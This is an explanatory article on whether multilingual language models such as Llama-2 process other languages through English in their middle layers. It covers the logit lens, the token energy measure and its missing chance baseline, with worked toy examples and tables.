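# Token energy and English decoding in the middle layers of multilingual language models

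## How a hidden state becomes a word, and what is in dispute

A multilingual language model is a neural network that continues text in more than one language. Most current ones are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers, the last of which produces a score for every possible next token. The training text is often split unevenly between languages. For Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta, it was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. Llama-2 still handles Chinese, and one popular explanation is that it translates the text into English internally, processes it in English, and translates the result back at the end.

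Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) tested that idea in *Do Llamas Work in English?* They found that the middle layers decode to English words, but the vectors in those layers point only weakly towards the vectors that the model uses to score words at its output. They proposed that the middle layers work in an abstract "concept space", which leans towards English and lies partly outside the space of words. The dispute is over whether the two measurements support that proposal.

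### From hidden state to word

At each token position a transformer holds one vector, the hidden state, and each layer adds something to it:

hⱼ = hⱼ₋₁ + fⱼ(hⱼ₋₁ and the hidden states at earlier positions)

Here hⱼ is the hidden state after layer j, and fⱼ is what that layer computes. The largest Llama-2 model has 80 layers, and each hidden state has 8,192 entries. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running sum the residual stream and treat it as a shared channel. Layers read from it through linear maps and write to it by addition, and what one layer writes stays there unless another layer cancels it. The stream has no privileged axes, because rotating it and every matrix that touches it to match would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Directions are therefore meaningful only relative to the model's own matrices, and a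 single coordinate means nothing by itself. Elhage and colleagues also found that, in larger models, the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output concentrate in a fairly small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves the rest mostly free to carry other information between layers.

The model normalizes the hidden state after the last layer. Llama-2 uses the method that *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) introduced, which divides a vector by the root of the mean of its squared entries. For (3, 4), the mean square is 12.5 and its root is 3.54, so the result is (0.85, 1.13). The result's length is always the square root of the number of entries, which is 1.41 here and about 90 for 8,192 entries, so only the direction of the hidden state affects the later steps. The model then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight, which the examples below ignore.

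The model then multiplies the hidden state by the unembedding matrix, U, which has one row, called a token vector, for each token in the vocabulary (32,000 in Llama-2). The dot product of the hidden state with a token vector is that token's score, or logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because only the differences between logits affect them. A token whose logit is 3.5 higher than another's is about 33 times as probable.

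Hidden states have the same shape at every layer, so one can apply the final normalization and U to earlier layers, a method called the logit lens. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced it in *interpreting GPT* (2020), after finding that GPT-2's intermediate states decode to sensible guesses at the next word well before the last layer. When Llama-2 is prompted to translate French "fleur" into Chinese, the last layer ranks 花 highest, but Wendler and colleagues show that intermediate layers decode to "flower".

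It is a bit surprising that this works, because training fits U only to the final hidden state. The lens depends on a concept in a middle layer already lying along the direction it will have at the output. *interpreting GPT* offers two reasons why that might roughly hold. Each layer only adds to the existing hidden state, so keeping the same coordinates is easy to learn, and the usual training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. But the same post describes a model that would break the lens. It computes exactly what GPT-2 computes, except that each layer first rotates its vectors, so the readout is nonsense even though no information is lost.

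Some real models come close to this. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the logit lens as setting the contributions of all later layers to zero. It reports that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top word is often the input token.

### Angles, projections and singular values

The cosine between two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For (3, 4) and (1, 0) it is 3/5, or 0.6.

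Projecting a vector onto a subspace means finding the point in that subspace nearest to the vector. The projection of (3, 4) onto the horizontal axis is (3, 0), which keeps 9 of the 25 units of squared length, or 36%. This fraction is the square of the cosine of the angle between the vector and the axis. In three dimensions, the projection of (5, 2, 14) onto the plane of the first two axes is (5, 2, 0), which keeps 29 of 225 units, or 13%.

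A toy model with three dimensions and three tokens could have the token vectors (10, 0, 0) for "flower", (0, 10, 0) for 花 and (−10, 0, 0) for "stone". The third coordinate of every token vector is zero, so the third coordinate of a hidden state affects the logits only through normalization. The logit lens normalizes the hidden state (5, 2, 14) to (0.58, 0.23, 1.62), which produces logits of 5.8, 2.3 and −5.8, and softmax gives "flower" a probability of 97%. The lens therefore assigns a high probability to an English word even though 87% of the hidden state's squared length lies in a direction that U maps to zero. That component shrinks the logits through normalization, but the long token vectors compensate.

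The token vectors of a real model, Llama-2, span all the available dimensions, as Wendler and colleagues note, so every direction in the hidden state affects the logits at least a little. Singular value decomposition ranks directions by the size of this effect. It finds a set of perpendicular unit vectors, called the right singular vectors, and gives each one a singular value σ, which is the norm of the logit vector that U produces from it. The first right singular vector has the largest σ of any direction, the second has the largest σ of any direction perpendicular to the first, and so on.

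In the toy model they are simply the three axes. A unit step along the first axis produces the logits (10, 0, −10), a list of length 14.1. A step along the second axis produces (0, 10, 0), of length 10, and a step along the third produces nothing. For a hidden state h with coordinates c₁, c₂, … along the right singular vectors,

‖Uh‖² = σ₁²c₁² + σ₂²c₂² + …

A state can therefore keep most of its length where σ is small, and little of that will show up in the logits.

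### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who reports that the middle layers of a model "are in English" could mean quite different things.

The weakest reading is decodability, meaning that some readout recovers an English word from the hidden state. A stronger reading is unembedding alignment, meaning that the directions carrying the state's content strongly affect U's output. The toy state is decodable but, if its content lies on the third axis, not aligned with the unembedding. A third reading is that the model computes in English, meaning that later layers use the English word as an intermediate step toward the answer, so changing the word would change the answer.

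Decodability does not establish that last claim. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that a hidden state can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Conversely, *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) warns that information the model relies on may never appear among the lens's top words. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between scripts, treats its own logit lens results as a signal of decodability rather than direct causal evidence, which seems about right. Alignment does not imply English either, because Chinese words also have token vectors, and a state could lie among the strongly read directions with no English in it.

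To find out what a model uses, researchers have to change something inside it and watch the output. The standard method is activation patching, which replaces a hidden state (or some other internal quantity) in one run with the corresponding one from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, walk through an example:

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its internal states.
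2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one chosen state with the saved one.
3. See how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat for other layers and positions.

The source prompt determines what the experiment tests. With "Il Colosseo è dentro" as the source, the landmark stays the same and the language changes, so the patch locates where the model represents the prompt's language.

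The direction of a patch also determines what it tests. Restoring a component in a broken run tests whether it is sufficient for the correct answer, while breaking it in a good run tests whether it is necessary. If the model needs two components to answer correctly, restoring only one in a run where both are broken does not recover the answer, but breaking either one in a good run ruins it. Either result holds only for the kind of prompts in the experiment.

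Patching a whole hidden state swaps its strongly read and weakly read parts together, so it can show that the state matters but not which directions within it matter. To find that out, the experimenter has to swap only the component inside a chosen subspace, a variant that Barez and colleagues also describe.

### Four ways concepts could sit relative to U

A middle layer could represent the concept of a flower along the token vectors, either as the direction of "flower" or as a blend of the directions for that word in several languages. *interpreting GPT* leans toward this view for GPT-2, speculating that the model mostly "thinks in predictive space". If the concept is represented this way, the logit lens should give the right words high probability, and most of the concept's representation should survive projection onto the directions U weights most heavily.

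Alternatively, the concept could be represented entirely in directions that are orthogonal to the token vectors and that only later layers use. The lens would then return a nearly uniform distribution over the vocabulary, or words unrelated to flowers, and the projection onto the token vectors would be close to zero. English words that appear reliably and with the right meaning are evidence against this arrangement.

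Wendler and colleagues favour the explanation that the model works in a concept space that overlaps only slightly with the token vectors, and more with the English ones because the model saw so much English in training. The lens can then decode English words even though the hidden state projects only weakly onto the token vectors. On this view, the rest of the hidden state carries context and information about which language the answer should be in. They still consider English a pivot, but "in a semantic, rather than a purely lexical, sense".

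The remaining possibility is that each concept corresponds to a word, but its direction is rotated relative to U until later layers align it. If the rotation is slight, the lens returns the right words with lower scores. If it is large, the lens returns wrong words or noise, and the projection could take almost any value. A readout that first undoes the rotation should do much better in both cases.

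There is some reason to take this seriously. Belrose and colleagues found that the statistics of hidden states differ more between layers that are further apart, and that a learned correction for each layer (their "tuned lens") predicts the final output much better than the plain logit lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) likewise assigns every token its own direction at every layer, which need not match the token's row in U.

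The toy model can act out all four.

| Where the concept lies | Hidden state | Probability of "flower" under the logit lens | Squared length in the plane of the token vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the token vectors | (14, 5, 2) | over 99.9% | 98% |
| Wholly off them | (0, 0, 15) | 33%, same as the other two tokens | 0% |
| Mostly off, small English-leaning overlap | (5, 2, 14) | 97% | 13% |
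| Along rotated word directions | (5, 2, 14) | 97% | 13% |

The bottom two rows are the same vector. A rotation that carries the first axis to the third, the second to the first and the third to the second turns (14, 5, 2) into (5, 2, 14). Undoing this rotation puts nearly all the length back in the plane of the token vectors. So an English readout and a low projection from a single state are not enough to distinguish an English-leaning concept space from a rotated dictionary. They are also consistent with a concept that lies entirely in the plane of the token vectors, plus a large amount of unrelated context, since (5, 2, 0) plus (0, 0, 14) gives the same vector.

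Many hidden states together provide better evidence than one. The same rotation turns (5, 14, 2), a clear case of 花, into (14, 2, 5), which the lens decodes as "flower" with near certainty, and an incautious observer would conclude that the Chinese word had passed through English. Such an accident is easy to arrange with three tokens, but with 32,000 tokens and thousands of dimensions, a large arbitrary rotation would mostly produce unrelated words. So if the lens consistently produces the correct English word, either the rotation is small or the overlap is real. Distinguishing the two requires a different readout or an intervention.

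The answer also bears on why researchers often find that concepts correspond to straight-line directions in a model's hidden states. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) derives such directions from the softmax output and the way gradient descent trains it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) points out that proofs of this kind formally cover only the last layer, just before U. If middle-layer concepts lie along the token vectors, or a fixed rotation away from them, someone could perhaps extend the argument to those layers. If they lie outside the output geometry altogether, the straight-line directions in the middle layers need another explanation.

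## The Llama-2 measurement: English words decoded from states that project weakly on tokens

Until 2024, the idea that chatbots work in English internally was mostly speculation. Wendler and colleagues quote a 2023 news report, according to which the machine "thinks in English and translates the conversation at the last moment into Estonian", and they knew of no study that had tested such a claim. Their own test, which won an Outstanding Paper Award at the August 2024 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, consists of two measurements on the same hidden states. One appears to support the idea strongly, but the other complicates it.

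### Prompts with one right answer

The experiments used Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). These models have 32, 40 and 80 layers, respectively, and hidden states with 4,096, 5,120 and 8,192 entries.

English dominates Llama-2's training text, but the text is so large, at two trillion tokens, that the 0.13% in Chinese amounts to 2.6 billion tokens and the 0.17% in German to 3.4 billion. Meta's paper *Llama 2* (2023) reports that 89.7% of the corpus is English, based on an automatic language identifier. The identifier could not assign 8.38% of the corpus to any language, partly because some of it is program code. English makes up 98% of the text it could identify, so the 89.7% figure, if anything, understates the imbalance.

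The logit lens returns tokens, and a token often belongs to no particular language. The token "an", for instance, is common in English, French and German. Wendler and colleagues therefore needed prompts whose next word was both obvious and unmistakably in one language. They built three kinds:

- A translation prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations ("vertu" 德, "siège" 座, "neige" 雪, "montagne" 山). It then gives "fleur" and breaks off after the opening quotation mark of the missing translation, so the next token should be 花.
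- A repetition prompt has the same layout with the same Chinese word on both sides, so the model only has to copy.
- A cloze prompt describes something and leaves a gap for its name, such as a thing that people give as a gift and that grows in gardens. Two solved examples come first. GPT-4 wrote the sentences in English, and the researchers translated them with the service DeepL.

The researchers searched Llama-2's vocabulary for single-token Chinese words whose English translation is also a single token, and found 139, mostly nouns. They translated these into German, French and Russian and removed any translation that starts with the same token as the English word, such as French "photographier" for "photograph". This left 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words. For translation into Chinese, they pooled the German, French and Russian sources, which made 353 prompts.

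They then applied the logit lens to the hidden state of the prompt's last token at every layer. In the "fleur" prompt, the probability of Chinese is the probability of 花, and the probability of English is the probability of "flower". The two don't add up to 1 because the other tokens in the vocabulary also receive some probability.

When the model can spell a word in several ways, the researchers added up the probabilities of every token that could begin it, with or without a space before it. For "flower" the sum includes "flow", "fl" and "f", and for a Chinese character it includes the first byte of the character's computer encoding. The sum can therefore include probability that belongs to other words, since many English words begin with "f". This probably matters little where the English word and its translation each have their own token, which is one reason to put more weight on the Chinese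 results than on the Russian ones.

Wendler and colleagues decided against the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a learned correction for each layer. The corrections are trained to match the model's final prediction, so a well-trained one would convert a middle-layer state that stands for "flower" to 花. The English stage would then be missing from the readout even if it existed in the model.

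### From "fleur" to 花

In the "fleur" example, which comes from the 7B model, the lens decodes nothing relevant in the early layers, then "flower", then 花. The average over all 353 prompts follows the same pattern in all three model sizes. Neither the Chinese word nor the English one gets noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the English word's probability rises sharply and then declines, while the Chinese word's grows slowly, overtakes it, and rises sharply over the last five layers. The source-language word stays at zero throughout, so the English decoded in the middle layers is not just a trace of a source word that happens to resemble English.

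The lens's output is also concentrated on relatively few tokens when it decodes English words, which makes them much stronger evidence than if they narrowly led a nearly flat distribution. Entropy measures in bits how widely the probability is spread. If 2ᵏ tokens are equally likely and the rest impossible, the entropy is k bits, so for a vocabulary of 32,000 it can't exceed about 15. It is around 14 bits in the first half of the layers, equivalent to a random choice among 16,000 tokens, and then falls steeply just as the probability of English rises. In the 70B model it drops to 1 or 2 bits, equivalent to a choice among two to four tokens.

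Wendler and colleagues also drew a two-dimensional map for German-to-Chinese translation in the 70B model, with hidden states and token vectors as points. English and Chinese words formed separate clusters, and the path from layer to layer went through the English cluster before reaching the Chinese one. They took the clusters as a sign that a state favoring the right English word also raises the probability of English words in general. The map isn't independent support for the detour, because its distances between states and tokens come from the same lens probabilities, and the method assigns the same fixed distance to every pair of tokens and every pair of states.

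### Token energy

The second measurement treats the hidden states as points in space instead of using the probabilities. In the 70B model, every hidden state has a length of about 90 after normalization, while the token vectors have an average length of 1.52 and a standard deviation of 0.23. A logit is the product of the two lengths and the cosine between the vectors, so it is roughly 138 times the cosine, ignoring the learned weights in the normalization.

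Because the multiplier is so large, small differences in angle can change the probabilities a lot. If a state had the same cosine with every token but one, that token would need a cosine only about 0.08 higher to get half of the total probability, even against 31,999 competitors. A state can therefore decode to "flower" with confidence even though it lies almost entirely in other directions, and the researchers wanted to know how much of the state lies in those directions.

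The reasoning starts from a hypothetical case like the toy model, in which all token vectors lie in a subspace with fewer dimensions than the hidden state. The logit lens could not detect any component of the state at right angles to that subspace, but later layers could still use that component to compute the next token. The angle between the state and the subspace would then measure how much of the state is irrelevant to an immediate prediction.

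Llama-2 has no such subspace, because its token vectors span all the dimensions. They do so unevenly, though. A quarter of the principal components (perpendicular directions, ranked by how much the token vectors vary along them) account for half of the variance, and 54% account for four fifths. So instead of an angle with a subspace, Wendler and colleagues took an average over the angles with all tokens. They call the result token energy and define its square as

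E(h)² = [ (1/v) · ‖Ûh‖² / ‖h‖² ] ÷ [ (1/v²) · ‖ÛÛᵀ‖²_F ]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- h is the hidden state after normalization, and v is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, 32,000.
- Û is the unembedding matrix U with each row rescaled to length 1, so that long token vectors count no more than short ones.
- Ûh is the list of dot products between h and the rescaled token vectors. Its squared length, divided by the squared length of h, is the sum of the squared cosines between h and all tokens. The factor 1/v turns the sum into an average.
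- ÛÛᵀ is a table with v rows and v columns that holds the cosine between every two token vectors, including each one with itself. The subscript F stands for the Frobenius norm, whose square is the sum of all squared entries. The factor 1/v² again makes it an average.

The numerator is the mean squared cosine of the hidden state with the tokens, and the denominator is the mean squared cosine of the tokens with one another. The squared length of h always equals d, its number of entries, so the formula reduces to (v/d) · ‖Ûh‖² / ‖ÛÛᵀ‖²_F. The researchers computed ÛᵀÛ instead of ÛÛᵀ. The two matrices have the same Frobenius norm, but in the 70B model ÛᵀÛ has 67 million entries rather than a billion.

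In the toy model, the token vectors are (10, 0, 0), (0, 10, 0) and (−10, 0, 0). The hidden state (5, 2, 14) has length 15, so its cosines with the tokens are 5/15, 2/15 and −5/15, and the mean of their squares is 0.08. The tokens have nine cosines with one another, counting each token with itself. Five of these have a square of 1 and the other four are 0, so the mean square is 0.56. The ratio of the two means is 0.144, and its square root, the token energy, is 0.38. The same steps give 1.05 for (14, 5, 2), which lies almost entirely in the plane of the tokens. An energy of 100% therefore means that a state is as close to the tokens as they are to one another on average, and a state can exceed 100%.

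Token energy is a square root, so its percentages are larger than the ratios they are computed from. At a token energy of 20%, the mean squared cosine is 4% of the average among tokens. At 30% it is 9%, more than twice as much.

### Three phases in the 70B model

Wendler and colleagues compared the two measurements for translation into Chinese in the 70B model and divided its 80 layers into three phases.

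| Layers | Entropy of the lens's output | Token energy | Leading language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises from 20% to 30% | Chinese |

For a prompt like the one with "fleur", the lens therefore returns almost nothing for the first 40 layers, "flower" for the next 30, and 花 for a short final stretch. The boundary at layer 70 is rounded. In *Does Artificial Intelligence work in English?*, an ETH Board news article about the study, co-author Robert West says that Chinese becomes more likely than English in the last four or five layers.

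The row for layers 41–70 is surprising because the lens puts almost all the probability on one English word, yet the state as a whole is no closer to the token vectors than it was in earlier layers, where the lens returned noise. The energy rises only when the output switches to Chinese.

The energy level varies considerably between models and tasks. In the plots for translation into Chinese, it runs between roughly 25% and 35% in the 7B model, but between roughly 10% and 20% in the 13B model. It is higher for translation from German into English, reaching around 40% in the 70B model and about 60% in the 7B model, perhaps because an English token has more close neighbors in Llama-2's vocabulary than a Chinese one. The figure of "about 20%" describes one model on one task. The more robust finding is that the energy stays low through the middle layers and rises at the end.

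### A concept space that leans towards English

To explain the phases, Wendler and colleagues proposed that the early layers prepare the input by joining tokens that belong to one word and combining words into larger units of meaning. None of this concerns the next token yet, so the states stay largely orthogonal to the token vectors, all the logits are small, and the entropy is high.

In the middle layers, the state enters the concept space. It moves closer to the tokens that can express the concept, especially the English ones, and the entropy drops. The token energy stays low because the state also carries information about context and language.

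The last layers then produce a word in the target language. No layers follow them, so they can discard information that doesn't affect the next token, and the token energy rises.

The energy curve supports only part of this account, which describes the states as "largely orthogonal" to the tokens in the early layers but not in the middle ones. The measured energy is about the same in both. This is consistent with the account because the energy is an average over 32,000 tokens, which hardly changes if the cosine with "flower" and a few related words rises by 0.1. However, only the logit lens provides evidence that the states move into concept space around layer 40. Token energy supports the claim that the middle-layer states contain a lot besides the word.

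The paper illustrates the model with vectors on a sphere in three dimensions. The token vectors lie on the equator. The left-right axis represents language, with English on the left and Chinese on the right. The front-back axis represents the concept, reduced to a scale of sweetness, and the vertical axis is left for context and other information. A hidden state starts at the north pole, at right angles to every token. It moves down towards the concept, then along the equator to the Chinese word for "sweet".

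The key assumption in the sketch is that English tokens have a larger concept component than Chinese ones. For example, let "sweet" be (−0.8, 0.6, 0) and its Chinese counterpart be (0.96, 0.28, 0), both of length 1. A middle-layer state at (0, 0.5, 0.87) has no language component, but its cosine is 0.30 with "sweet" and 0.14 with the Chinese word, so the lens returns English. Three quarters of the state's squared length lies on the vertical axis, which no token shares. The lens can therefore return English even when the state is not "in English" in any ordinary sense. West describes the real model in similar terms in the ETH Board's article, saying that it represents concepts "similarly to English words".

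A model that translated into English first would instead choose the word "flower" and continue as though the prompt had been English. Developers already do this themselves when they translate a user's question into English, have the model answer it, and translate the answer back. West objects to that practice because it loses whatever English can't express. A concept space that leans towards English might keep such distinctions, though it could still distort them. To test this, Wendler and colleagues suggest borrowing experiments from psycholinguistics, for instance on concepts whose emotional connotations differ between languages, or on languages that use one word where others have two.

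Low token energy is evidence against a middle-layer state that consists of the English word and little else, but it is much weaker evidence against a state that also contains everything the later layers still need. If the model had fully settled on "flower" by layer 50, one might expect its state to resemble the one it has when it is about to output an English word. In the 70B model, such states reach an energy of around 40%, while the middle layers of a translation into Chinese stay near 20%. That difference favors the concept space. But layer 50 has to keep context that the last layers can discard. A model that had translated "fleur" into English would still have to keep track of the fact that the answer should be Chinese and that the prompt is a list of word pairs, and this information would also lower the energy.

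### Repetition, Estonian and Mistral-7B

The order of noise, then English, then the target language held for almost every combination of task, language and model size. The exception was repetition in Chinese, where the probability of the Chinese word rose together with that of the English word, or faster. In the other languages, English still came first on the repetition task, but by less than on the translation and cloze tasks.

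An English stage is odd in a task where the model only has to copy a word. Wendler and colleagues tentatively suggest that the model must first understand that the task is copying, and that this understanding happens in concept space. To explain the Chinese exception, they point to tokenization. All the Chinese words in the experiment are single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words. They argue that the model has less need to go through English when a language has whole-word tokens.

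Their own test of Estonian fits badly with the tokenization argument. Estonian makes up less than 0.005% of the training data, the cutoff for the language table in *Llama 2*, and only one of the 99 Estonian words in the experiment is a single token. If that argument were right, the English stage should be especially clear. On the repetition task, however, the 7B model behaved much as it does in Chinese, with the Estonian word already more probable than the English one in the intermediate layers. The counting rule for multi-token words may partly explain this, since it credits Estonian with every token that could begin the word. Tokenization also can't fully explain the Chinese result, because the same single-token words do go through an English stage in the translation task.

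On translation, Estonian followed the general pattern. The middle layers decoded to the correct English word and the last layers moved to Estonian, though the final answers were right less often than in the other languages. The cloze task was too hard for the model. It gave the right Estonian word no probability after the last layer, and slightly more than zero in the middle layers, where the lens decodes to English. The researchers suspect that accepting synonyms or using examples written by people would have raised the score.

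They also ran the three tasks in Chinese on Mistral-7B, which is outside the Llama family, and found the same pattern in both the language probabilities and the energy. They say this suggests that their findings are universal, but one additional model of similar size seems to be weak evidence for that. They were more careful about the role of the training data, and proposed testing versions of Llama-2 trained on a different mix of languages next.

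### What the authors concede

Some of the limits Wendler and colleagues list are about scope. The method needs access to a model's parameters, so it can't be used on closed models such as GPT-4. The tasks are simple, or "toy-like" in their word, with one-word answers. A model that translates isolated nouns through something like English might work differently when it writes a paragraph or answers a question about local customs.

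The interpretation has other limits. The logit lens recovers only what a state implies about the next token. Everything else in the state, such as information that other positions will look up or the intermediate steps of a calculation, enters the analysis as noise. The researchers also say that they understand little about how the concept space is structured in its thousands of real dimensions, and their account of it is a sketch that agrees with their measurements.

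The measurements are also observational, since nobody changed a hidden state to see whether the answer changed with it. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), from the same group, later did this with activation patching in *Separating Tongue from Thought* and reported evidence for concept representations that don't depend on language.

The most important caveat about token energy is that Llama-2's U has full rank, so every direction in the state affects at least some logits. In the sketch, by contrast, the sphere's vertical axis is orthogonal to the token vectors, and a state can store any amount of information there without affecting a single logit. Wendler and colleagues acknowledge the full rank when they introduce the metric, but in their discussion they write that much of the state's energy lies in directions "largely orthogonal" to the token vectors, which therefore don't matter for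 predicting the next token. With full rank, the most one can conclude is that these directions matter less, and a single average over all tokens doesn't show how much less or which directions they are.

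## What the token energy number can and cannot show

Wendler and colleagues treat a token energy of about 20% as low. Their scale gives token vectors a score of 100% on average, but it has no reference point for the score of a state that points in an arbitrary direction. If that score were 85%, the middle-layer states would lie remarkably far from the tokens, but if it were 20%, their token energy would tell us almost nothing about them.

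The paper doesn't give the chance level or any of the derivations below. The derivations use the paper's formula and its figures for the 70B model, plus added assumptions that are stated where they are used.

### What a random direction scores

The formula is easier to interpret when it is broken up by direction. The outer product of a vector with itself is a square table of all the products of two of its entries. Let C = ÛᵀÛ/v be the average of these tables over all unit token vectors. C has d perpendicular eigenvectors, and the eigenvalue pᵢ of each one is the mean squared cosine between the tokens and that eigenvector. The eigenvalues add up to 1 because each token's squared cosines with the d eigenvectors do.

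Suppose a hidden state has a fraction aᵢ of its squared length along direction i. Its mean squared cosine with the tokens is then the sum of all the pᵢaᵢ. For the tokens themselves, the fractions average out to pᵢ, so their mean squared cosine with one another is the sum of the pᵢ². Squared energy is the ratio of the two:

E(h)² = (p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + …) ÷ (p₁² + p₂² + …)

In the toy model with three tokens, the eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the formula again gives 0.38 for the state (5, 2, 14).

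A random direction has, on average, 1/d of its squared length along each eigenvector. The numerator is then 1/d, and

E(random) = 1 ÷ √(d × (p₁² + p₂² + …))

In thousands of dimensions, nearly all random directions score close to this value. In the toy model, this value is 77%, so the score of (5, 2, 14) is well below chance.

If the tokens were spread evenly over all directions, every pᵢ would be 1/d and every state would have a token energy of 100%, whatever it represented. The chance level falls as the spread becomes more uneven, so a low energy can come from the state or from the vocabulary.

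### The missing baseline for Llama-2 70B

The figures that Wendler and colleagues report for variance (50% in the first 25% of the principal components, 80% in the first 54%) divide the directions into three bands. If the eigenvalues are equal within each band, they are 2 times the average in the first quarter, 1.03 times in the next 29% and 0.43 times in the last 46%. The sum of the pᵢ², multiplied by d, comes to

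0.25 × 2² + 0.29 × 1.03² + 0.46 × 0.43² ≈ 1.4

and a random direction scores 1/√1.4, or about 85%.

That would make 20% look extraordinary, but principal component analysis normally subtracts the mean first, which removes any direction that all the token vectors share. Token energy keeps that direction. Even if it holds only a small part of the total, it can greatly lower the chance level, because the formula squares the eigenvalues. If one direction holds 2% of the total and the bands share the other 98%, the sum of the pᵢ² more than triples, and the chance level drops to 47%. If the direction holds 5%, which requires a typical cosine of only 0.22 between it and the tokens, the chance level is 21%.

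| Share held by one dominant direction | Score of a random direction | Lowest score any state could have |
|---|---|---|
| No such direction | 85% | 56% |
| 2% | 47% | 30% |
| 5% | 21% | 14% |
| 10% | 11% | 7% |

If the published figures do include the mean, the dominant direction belongs inside the first band, which changes these results very little.

Llama-2 very probably has such a direction. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, found that the model's unembedding matrix has a single large singular value followed by a much flatter tail. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, cite evidence that the token vectors of transformers spread almost evenly around a center that lies away from the origin. They also cite an analysis that attributes this offset to Adam, the usual training algorithm.

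It is harder to say how strong the direction is in the 70B model. Cancedda's singular values can't be converted directly into the pᵢ, because they come from token vectors that keep their different lengths and include the normalization weights. Other models are a poor guide because anisotropy, the uneven spread of vectors, can differ widely between them. One common measure of anisotropy is the share of the total squared singular values that comes from the largest one, after centering. *The Shape of Learning* (2023) applies this measure to the states inside transformers. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compared the anisotropy of six recent models and found that GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had about 60 times as much as the next highest.

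The first hint that chance is well below 85% is in the last column of the table. If there were no dominant direction and the eigenvalues within each band were equal, every state would score at least 56%, but the 70B model's states score 20%. So either a dominant direction exists, or these states lie mostly along a few directions whose eigenvalues are far smaller than the lowest band's average.

The entropy of the logit lens gives the other hint. Energy is proportional to the root mean square of a state's cosines with the tokens, which is 1/√8192, or 0.011, for a random direction. If a state's logits follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the entropy is about s²/1.39 bits below its maximum. In the first 40 layers it is about 1 bit below, so s is about 1.2. A logit is about 138 times a cosine, so the cosines have a standard deviation of about 0.0084 and a root mean square at least that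 large. A random direction would then have an energy of at most about 26%, which is 1.3 times that of these states.

This estimate is fragile because it ignores the learned weights in the final normalization. If those weights doubled the logits, the limit would double to about 53%. Still, the estimate suggests that the early states could be fairly ordinary directions relative to U.

That would not be surprising, because early states still consist largely of the input token's vector. The blog post *Inside LLaMA 2* (2023) reports that a token's input and output vectors in the 7B model have an average correlation of 0.016, about what one would expect of random vectors with 4,096 entries. The post compares each token's input vector only with that token's output vector, so it doesn't give the energy of the input vectors, but it gives no sign that they lie especially far from the output vectors.

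Whether 20% is below chance depends on the denominator of the energy formula, which the paper doesn't report. Wendler and colleagues evidently computed it, since a footnote explains how they made the calculation more efficient. Anyone who reruns the energy calculation with their released code will also have to compute it. Their data page on Hugging Face offers hidden states from all three model sizes but not the denominator, which can be computed from U alone.

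### How little alignment a confident word needs

Consider a hidden state with a cosine of 0.1 with the vector for "flower". Only 1% of its squared length lies along that vector, but the logit is about 138 times the cosine, or 13.8. If all the other logits are zero, the probability of "flower" is

e^13.8 ÷ (e^13.8 + 31,999) ≈ 97%

The effect on the energy is small. Suppose the rest of the state has an energy of 20% and "flower" is a typical token, with an energy of 100%. The squared energy of the combination is 0.99 × 0.04 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.05, so the energy rises from 20% to about 22%.

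This example simplifies a lot. In a real state the other logits aren't zero. If they varied as much as they do for a random direction, with a standard deviation of about 1.5, "flower" would still get around 90%. The vectors of related tokens such as "flowers" point in similar directions, so those tokens would take some of the probability. The energy calculation also assumes that the word and the rest of the state don't reinforce or cancel each other across the vocabulary. In the extreme cases where they do, the result could range from 10% to 30%. Token vectors also differ in length, but the energy calculation treats them as equally long. At the same cosine, a token whose vector is one standard deviation longer than average has a logit about 2 higher, which makes it 8 times as probable.

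An even smaller difference in cosine can determine which language the lens favors. A difference of 0.014 makes one token about 7 times as probable as another. If the cosine were 0.100 for "flower" and 0.086 for 花, the lens would give English 85% and Chinese 12%. Measured by squared length, the state would be 1% "flower" and 0.74% 花, so it would be hard to call it an English state. The paper's phrase "overwhelmingly English internal representations" describes the probabilities well, but the state itself could be almost equally aligned with the English and Chinese tokens.

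In 8,192 dimensions, two arbitrary tokens differ by about that much in their cosine with an arbitrary state, so a 7-to-1 lead for one word over another in a single state could easily arise by chance. The English readout is credible because the correct word stands out from 32,000 candidates across hundreds of prompts.

A probability of 97% in a middle layer is also somewhat hard to interpret, because training fits U only to the final state. *The Latin Substrate* warns that logit lens probabilities can be poorly calibrated, especially in early layers, and limits its lens analysis to the last ten layers. The lens is probably more reliable for identifying the top word than for estimating that word's probability.

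### What this means for the three phases

If a confident word can require as little as two percentage points of energy, we would expect the energy curve to be flat over the first 70 layers whether or not the word lies exactly along its token vector. So the curve can't distinguish the first two phases. It also can't show that the concept in the second phase lies off the token vectors, because the 1% that matters may lie on them while the other 99% holds context.

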